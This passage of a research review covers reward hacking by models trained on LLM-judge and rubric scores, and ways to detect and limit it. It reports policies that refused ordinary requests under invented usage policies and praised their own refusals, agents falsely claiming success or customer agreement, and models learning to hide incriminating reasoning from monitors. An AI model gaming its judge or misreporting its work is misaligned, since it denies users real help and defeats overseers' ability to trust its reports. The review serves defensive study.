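| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics gave much more weight to what an answer included than to what it avoided. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall.

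The airline's four-line rubric has the same bias. Seven of its ten points are for doing or stating something, three are for not saying anything false, and none are for brevity. A model trained on it could repeat the fare rules in every message without losing points.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The judges without the rubric were still told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. Those instructions are sensible, but they favour the original model, and no physicians compared the two sets of answers. The study also shows only that long answers, false claims and satisfied criteria increased together. Nobody retrained the model on a rubric with more penalties to see whether the decline would stop.

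Quality fell less when the judge was stronger. In medicine, overall quality, as GPT-5.4 rated it without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points in the run with the weak judge and by 0.95 points in the run with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. But even the best of the four trained models beat the model it started from on only 37.6% of questions.

HealthBench also grades with a rubric, and it couldn't have revealed this problem. On its questions, the model trained on the strong judge's scores gained ten points under the rubric, but the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on about 57% of the questions that had a clear winner. A developer who trains on one rubric and tests on another, using two good judges from different companies, can still miss a fault that neither rubric mentions.

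### Judges that reason before they score

Mahmoud and colleagues prompted existing models to act as both of their training judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, trained their own judges so that they could vary the design. Their paper, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, follows Gao and colleagues' plan. The reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used those scores to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

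Some of these judges give a score immediately, while others write out their reasoning first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges by *distillation*, which means teaching a small model to reproduce a larger one's output. Here, the judges learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the scores of GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers then refined these judges with reinforcement learning. Finally, they trained three small policies on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies on 1,000 new requests.

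The judges that didn't reason failed at every size. Most policies ended up with the maximum score of 9 from their training judge and a low score from the reference judge. With a larger training judge, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. None of the four KL penalty strengths tested prevented the fall either, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding.

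With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then jumped and stayed high. From the graphs alone, this would appear to solve reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from the trained model built on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same approach in all of them. The model no longer did what users asked. It refused ordinary requests, citing a usage policy it had invented to forbid exactly that request. It then added text that made the answer look finished, followed by what appeared to be an outside assessment praising the refusal. The reference judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the answers high scores for obeying it.

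The judge's prompt already included an instruction to give a very low score to any answer written to manipulate the judge. The researchers rewrote the prompt to target this trick and added rules to the system instructions, but the reference judge still failed to detect it. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed immediately that they were refusals.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored lower on the hard prompts, at 39.1%. The two policies built on Qwen models did less well on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

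A Llama policy trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The policy restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1, which graded the answers, tended to treat these as the user's requirements and marked the other model down for not meeting them.

These results complicate the case for a strong judge, since Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, as their strong judge. Its scores tracked the panel's in their runs, but it gave top marks to refusals in Liu and colleagues' runs. The two studies differ in several ways, including the use of detailed rubrics in the first. Training length may be another reason the results differ, since Mahmoud and colleagues stopped before step 500 and Liu and colleagues' scores jumped after step 700. This is only a possibility, because steps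 aren't equivalent across the two set-ups, but Mahmoud and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether the judge would stay reliable for 1,000 steps.

### Why agreement did not predict the result

Before using the judges in training, Liu and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with the reference judge on ordinary answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that suits numerical scores. It is 0 for chance agreement and, on the scale used here, 100 for perfect agreement.

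| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |

The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the distilled 8B judge did, yet policies trained on its scores scored low. In the last three rows, two judges with almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, had opposite results, and the one with the better result was half the size. The difference came from whether they had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning.

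Part of the explanation is that the researchers measured agreement on answers from a pool of other models, none of which had been trained for 1,000 steps to raise the judge's score. A judge can be right about nearly all of those answers and still give a 9 to a bad answer that none of those models would write, and training on the judge's scores will lead a model to write such answers.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective in training. That is true if effective means scoring well with the reference judge, but the policies that scored well were the ones that refused to do the work. The same figures could also mean that distillation passed on the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so that whatever fooled the small training judge also fooled the large reference judge. The high scores in the last two rows would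 then mean that the two judges were no longer independent. The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that other models share some of those blind spots.

A judge's agreement with people can be equally uninformative. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical experts' labels, using macro-F1. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and the three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Exploitation climbed in one training run but not in another, even though their judges' macro-F1 scores differed by only about four points.

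### Where training on a judge worked

The best evidence that training on a judge's scores can improve a model's ability comes from tests scored without a judge. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers, such as equations that can be written in many forms, are hard for a program to check. They then tested it on five mathematics competitions with definite answers. A model that had only learned how to get higher scores from the judge would not have improved on these tests.

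| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| Rule, with reference answers | 35.7% |
| Best of three reward models | 36.1% |
| The 1.7B model judging its own answers | 38.8% |
| A 32B judge, prompted | 41.9% |
| A 32B judge, after training on the policy's own answers | 43.4% |

The judges in the last three rows were not given the correct answers to the training problems. The rule was, but it often failed to match a correct answer written in a different form. On problems that a program can check easily, training on the rule's scores raised accuracy to 39.6%, and training on the scores of the judge, which was given the reference answers, raised it to 40.9%. So the judge's large advantage appeared where the rule was poor at checking answers.

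Whitehouse and colleagues' results also help explain why static tests mislead. One of their reward models led a public ranking of reward models, but a policy trained on it scored only 36.0%. Two more 32B judges, trained on other models' answers, became more accurate on that kind of answer but didn't produce better policies. A judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers better predicted how well the policy would perform. The 1.7B judge got 56.6% of those right, the prompted 32B judge 70.3% and the trained one 81.1%, and the policies trained on them ranked in the same order. This comparison covers only three judges, and their accuracy was measured on answers the policy wrote before training, not on those it wrote later.

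They also report gains on open-ended chat, including a rise from 6.9% to 14.7% on Arena-Hard's creative writing. But GPT-4.1 judged those responses, and Liu and colleagues' policy deceived the same judge on the same benchmark, so the chat gains are much weaker evidence than the mathematics results.

The same distinction applies to *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The best version gave the judge a rubric for each question and asked for one overall rating. In relative terms, it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions) than the version trained on ratings without a rubric.

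GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench responses in that study, and Mahmoud and colleagues later found that judge easy to exploit. The 31% may therefore partly reflect the model learning to exploit the judge. The 7% is more reliable because it comes from multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key.

A second experiment, which trained on HealthBench's own questions and tested on 1,000 others, shows where the benefit came from:

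| What the training judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer to compare with | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The same judge scored every row, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the scores themselves, unless some of the rewards led the model to exploit the judge more than others did.

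Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, gave the judge source material that the policy couldn't see. They wrote rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and trained Llama 3.1 8B on a judge's verdicts. The model also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to those documents. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study that used rules for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either alone.

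Training on a judge's scores produces the clearest gains on questions with a right answer, where the judge can work through the problem and a wrong answer is hard to disguise. It fails most clearly on essays, advice and other open-ended writing, where the judge has little to go on besides the text itself. Most developers who use a judge do so because their task is open-ended.

The evidence for these failures also comes from a small number of runs. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of subject and judge once, so they can't tell how much results vary between runs. Both main studies use a model or a panel of models as the reference, and Liu and colleagues' results show how badly a reference model can be fooled. If Mahmoud and colleagues' panel shares errors with the training judges, the true exploitation rates are higher than the published ones.

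### From single answers to agents

In nearly all of these experiments, the model writes one answer and stops. There is less evidence on agents. Results from Shum and colleagues' coding agent and Mehta and colleagues' simulated company show that a learned score can help an agent and that the wrong one can make training collapse. They leave open how the training judge's score and an independent score diverge over a long run.

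When an agent changes records, an evaluator can check the records themselves, which isn't possible with a model that writes essays. For example, an airline's database shows whether the agent changed a booking, regardless of what the agent says it did. A policy that learned to refuse every request and praise its own refusals would fail the database check on every task that required a change.

In other respects an agent has more room to exploit a judge. The judge reads the agent's stated reasoning, its messages and sometimes files the agent wrote, and any of these can contain a false claim of success. Lù and colleagues' judges already accepted such claims from agents that hadn't been trained to make them. If the airline trained its agent on a judge like that, a run in which the agent wrote that the customer had agreed would tend to score higher than an otherwise identical run in which it didn't.

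The database check wouldn't catch this, because the booking would be correct either way. As the agent improves, there will be more groups in which every attempt passes the check, and in those groups only the judge's scores will determine the update. The judge would therefore have the most influence over training when the airline's rule-based results looked best.

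## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the judge

To catch exploitation during training, a developer needs to take measurements that are not part of the reward, often enough to notice when the best checkpoint has passed.

### What to plot during training

Before training starts, the developer sets aside a fixed set of tasks. At each checkpoint the agent attempts all of them, and the developer plots five curves:

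- the training judge's average score
- the reference judge's average score on the same runs
- the pass rate on the rule-based checks
- the average length of the agent's messages
- the share of a random sample of runs that people call good without seeing either judge's scores

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored their models with two judges every 20 training steps. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, as the reference judge. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the reference judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Late in that run, every answer reached the maximum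 length, so answer length is worth plotting even though it doesn't measure quality.

The automatic curves can follow the same schedule. People might read a sample every 100 steps, and whenever another curve moves suddenly.

The developer should stop training when the training score is still rising but the reference score has stayed below its best for two checkpoints in a row and has fallen by more than chance would explain. A large gap between the two judges isn't enough reason to stop, because the reference judge may be stricter. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. A clear fall in the rule-based pass rate or the human sample is enough reason on its own. If the reference score suddenly jumps, someone should read some runs before training continues, because the models that learned to refuse requests and praise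 their own refusals produced a similar jump.

### Reading a training log

Suppose the airline tests its agent on 300 reserved tasks, and people read 100 of the runs at each checkpoint:

| Step | Training judge | Reference judge | Database check | Good runs in human sample | Words per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 61% | 55 | 240 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 70% | 64 | 260 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 76% | 69 | 290 |
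| 400 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 75% | 63 | 410 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 74% | 52 | 620 |

The checkpoint to keep is step 300. By then the gap between the judges had grown from 0.02 to 0.09, but the agent was still improving on every measure of quality. A developer who stopped training when the gap reached a fixed size might have stopped too early.

At step 400 the evidence is unclear. If scores typically vary by about 0.25 from run to run, chance could easily move the reference average by 0.02 and the human sample by six points. By step 500 the reference average has fallen by 0.07 and the human sample by 17 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. The developer stops there and goes back to step 300.

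With only the database check, training would have seemed to level off harmlessly. The agent still changes the right bookings, so the decline must be in how it deals with customers. The length of its messages is a clue, and people who read them might find that the agent now repeats the fare rules several times and that the training judge counts each repetition as a clear explanation.

Choosing the best of five checkpoints favours a lucky one, so the developer should use other tasks and another scorer for the final report.

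### The self-internalization gap

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stopping signal that needs no second judge. During training, the model sees only the question. If training works, its answers should become similar to those it would write if it could also see the rubric.

To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the same model found each answer, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it. If *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token, *D* is the set of questions and *K* is the number of answers to each, the *self-internalization gap* at checkpoint *t* is:

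$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{without rubric}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{with rubric}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

Here *o* is an answer written with the rubric in view. If its tokens have an average log-probability of −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.9 − (−0.6) = −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. The gap rises towards zero as the model learns what the rubric rewards, and the developer stops training when the gap levels off.

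In each of the four main training runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, both peaked in the middle of training.

The signal also worked for models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Across the three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. Both losses are small, so stopping at the gap's peak would mainly have saved computing time in these runs.

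The gap could also close if the rubric-guided answers got worse, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel score those answers too. In the medical run with the weak judge, their scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when given the rubric, about twice what any checkpoint of that run scored without it.

The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect a bad rubric. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end of training, even in the medical run whose final model lost to the original when judges compared their answers without the rubric. The experiments covered single answers, not agents.

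### Planting a bias to test the monitoring

In an ordinary training run nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, so nobody can say how quickly a monitor caught it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a known bias in the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges:

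$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

The first judge scores the answer against the rubric. The second checks only for one planted feature and returns *b* = 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The planted features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The weight α was 0.5 in the main experiments.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions (VerInstruct) and one for health questions (HealthBench). In six of the eight runs the model learned to exploit the bias. They date the onset to the first step at which two things pass a threshold: the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers. The last column gives the estimate of their best detector, which saw only the combined score:

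| Dataset and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Models tended to exploit a feature sooner if it already accompanied good answers, probably because rewarding good answers also reinforced the feature. Six runs are too few to confirm this pattern. However, a 300-step pilot would have missed half of these exploits, so a clean pilot is weak evidence that a longer run will be free of them.

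The exploitation made the models worse at following instructions. On IFBench, a separate test of this skill, the three models that had exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 31.7 for the untrained model and 33.3 for a model trained without the planted bias. Some of the affected models lost little on Arena-Hard, where a language model grades the answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that this grader also rewards some of the same features.

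The detector is an agent that reads the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics from the training log, compares early answers with late ones, and guesses at a shortcut. It then writes programs to count how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it began to spread. Its best version misdated this onset by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the layout run, where the true onset is uncertain. Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, also found the exploitation in all six runs, but misdated the onset by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

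This comparison includes only runs with exploitation, so it can't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. A planted word is probably also easier to find than a judge's natural weaknesses, and a model may exploit several of those at once.

### Why adding judges has limits

If monitoring finds a problem, a developer can use a stronger judge, which reduced exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, or combine several judges. Before rubric rewards, researchers trained several reward models and used their average or lowest score, so an answer that only one model scored too highly gained less. Yang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of such ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that they help against overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

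Suppose three judges each wrongly credit 5% of an agent's claims, including 1% that all three wrongly credit. Requiring a unanimous verdict cuts the false credit from 5% to 1%. But training still rewards the claims in that 1%, and it no longer rewards false claims that only one or two judges accept. The agent will therefore make more and more of the kind of claim that all three judges wrongly credit.

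Peng and colleagues found little overlap between the errors of three leading judges, so a panel can look very reliable on ordinary outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues, however, compared their panel with medical experts and found that its unanimous verdict had a macro-F1 of 80.5, slightly below that of its best member. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the experts' own inconsistency, but combining the judges removed hardly any of it. The invented usage policies that fooled one judge during training also fooled another that was not used in training.

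The best addition to a panel is therefore a scorer that uses different evidence. For the airline, a program that reads the booking database will share fewer errors with the judge than a second language model reading the same conversation would.

### Dropping criteria at random

If the rubric stays fixed throughout training, a model can learn one template that satisfies a criterion such as "well organised" on every task. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All attempts at the same task are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

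Suppose two runs each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. Dropping half the criteria at random cuts both leads to 2 on average, but the first run's lead is either 4 or 0 at each step, while the second's usually stays near 2. The update is noisier for a run that depends on one criterion, so narrow tricks may be learned more slowly. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

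These are the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. The best scores with and without dropout hardly differ in medicine and differ by about two points in science. A developer who monitors the run and stops at the peak would therefore get most of the benefit without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

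The smaller gains are also uncertain, because nearly every result comes from one training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model. With about half the criteria dropped, one run averaged 26.2 late in training, compared with 23.2 without dropout, but a repeat averaged 23.1 and so showed no gain.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, so if one copy is dropped, the others still reward the same trick. If three overlapping criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It beat ordinary dropout in all six published comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with the weak repeat run, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

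The training rubrics in these tests averaged nearly 30 criteria. The airline's judge has three, so a method that always keeps at least three would never drop any.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Monitoring reveals a faulty rubric only after the model has started to exploit it. A developer can look for faults earlier by asking another model to write a bad answer that the rubric would reward.

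*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 169 questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials and gives no such figure. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the evidence supports no figure, scored 36.

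In the full test, each of eleven models writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an attack, which is an answer meant to exploit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores both the attack and an honest answer prepared in advance. Opus 5 then checks the attack against a list of claims that the evidence does and doesn't allow. The attack succeeds if it goes beyond what the evidence allows and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

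On 150 questions, attacks succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other models in between. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. No attack on those 45 succeeded against rubrics written from the list of allowed claims, so sound rubrics are possible for these questions. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 from 67% to 49%. The rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, but by amounts chance could explain.

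Attack success rates depend heavily on which model checks the attacks. Qin and colleagues tested 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, with GPT-5.5 as the attacker, and changed only the checker. The success rate was 33.3% with Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody knows which checker is most accurate. Opus 5 also checked the attacks in the main ranking, so its first place there is less secure than it looks.

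The airline can use the method without the ranking. Suppose the flight search is down when a customer asks for the cheapest later flight. If the rubric gives points for naming a flight and its price but none for saying that the search failed, it would reward an agent for inventing both. The airline should also test the exact rubric it plans to use. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard questions, and on 27 of those questions attacks beat some of the six but not others.

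*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to repair the rubric. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, the answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

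The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where a good rubric should give the better answer the higher score:

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible defects | 71.7% |
| Revised using answers with no deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

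Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped much less than making it produce a bad answer that passed the rubric. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain there came from better criteria rather than more of them.

Three small models trained on the repaired rubrics then beat those trained on competing rubrics on 13 of 15 measures. But GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' refusing model had fooled, judged all of these results. The study doesn't track scores from both a training judge and a reference judge during training, so it offers only indirect evidence that repaired rubrics are harder to exploit. The repair also depends on a model detecting the defect, so if every model involved makes the same factual error, none of them will add a criterion against it.

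### Changing the rubric during training, and penalising errors

An attack before training can't reveal everything the agent will learn later, so several methods update the rubric as the model changes. Qin and colleagues cite EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and ARCO. Mahmoud and colleagues cite the argument that a rubric written in advance can miss faults that appear only as the model changes. A developer might, for example, compare the current agent's runs with those from an earlier checkpoint and write criteria for any new faults.

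Adding criteria during training makes the training curve harder to interpret. If the airline adds a strict criterion at step 300, the score may drop even though the agent hasn't changed. The reserved tasks therefore need a fixed rubric. And if the same model writes the new criteria and judges them, it will miss the same problems when doing both.

Criteria that penalise errors address a different weakness, which is that rubrics give heavy weight to including things. Rubrics written by people can have this weakness too. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, 76.1% of the weight is for including something and 22.5% is for avoiding faults. Yang and colleagues describe RIFL, a method that adds a standard set of criteria against known tricks to every rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest targeted penalties as a next step.

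Penalties cover only the faults that someone thought of, and they work only if the judge recognises those faults. Liu and colleagues' judge failed to do so even with explicit instructions.

A heavy penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. The airline's four-line rubric gives 3 of its 10 points for avoiding false statements, so an agent that stays silent scores 0.3. If the airline raised that weight from 3 to 10, the silent agent would score 10 out of 17, or 0.59. An agent that handled everything else correctly but made one false remark would score 7 out of 17, or 0.41, so training would favour silence. Using the database check as a gate prevents this, because an agent that never changes the booking fails that check.

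### Keeping the agent's reasoning from the judge

A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI advises against showing this reasoning to automated graders during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The aim is to stop models from learning to evade the people and programs that monitor their reasoning.

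Suppose the airline's agent writes, "The customer hasn't agreed, but I'll say she did." A judge that reads this will lower the score. A run with the same false claim but no admission will score higher, so the agent learns in training to leave out the admission. The agent still cheats, and the airline has lost its clearest evidence of it.

If the judge can't see the agent's reasoning, the agent can't use it to persuade the judge, though the agent's messages and files can still mislead the judge. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and alert a person, as long as the monitor's verdict is never used to calculate the reward.

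The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had exposed the chain of thought to some graders while training recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions during training and again before deployment.

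### What only readers and outcomes can show

A person who reads an agent's runs can notice a fault that no rubric lists and no judge detects, such as the disguised refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

The number of runs to read depends on how common the exploit is. A random sample of 30 runs has a 96% chance of including an exploit that appears in 10% of runs, but only a 26% chance if it appears in 1%. Reviewers should therefore also read the runs with the highest training scores, where exploits are likely to be more common. They should exclude those runs when estimating the agent's success rate, because they aren't a random sample.

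Some failures can't be detected from the run. A customer may agree to a flight because she misread the arrival date, and the conversation and the database will both look correct. The airline learns of the problem only when she misses a meeting and disputes the charge.

Outcome labels like this arrive weeks too late to stop a training run, but they can show whether training changed what a score means. Suppose the old and new agents serve similar customers, and among runs scored 8 or more, 5% of the old agent's customers disputed the charge, compared with 12% of the new agent's. Scores in that range would no longer indicate the same quality of service, even if both judges and every reader approved of the new agent's runs.
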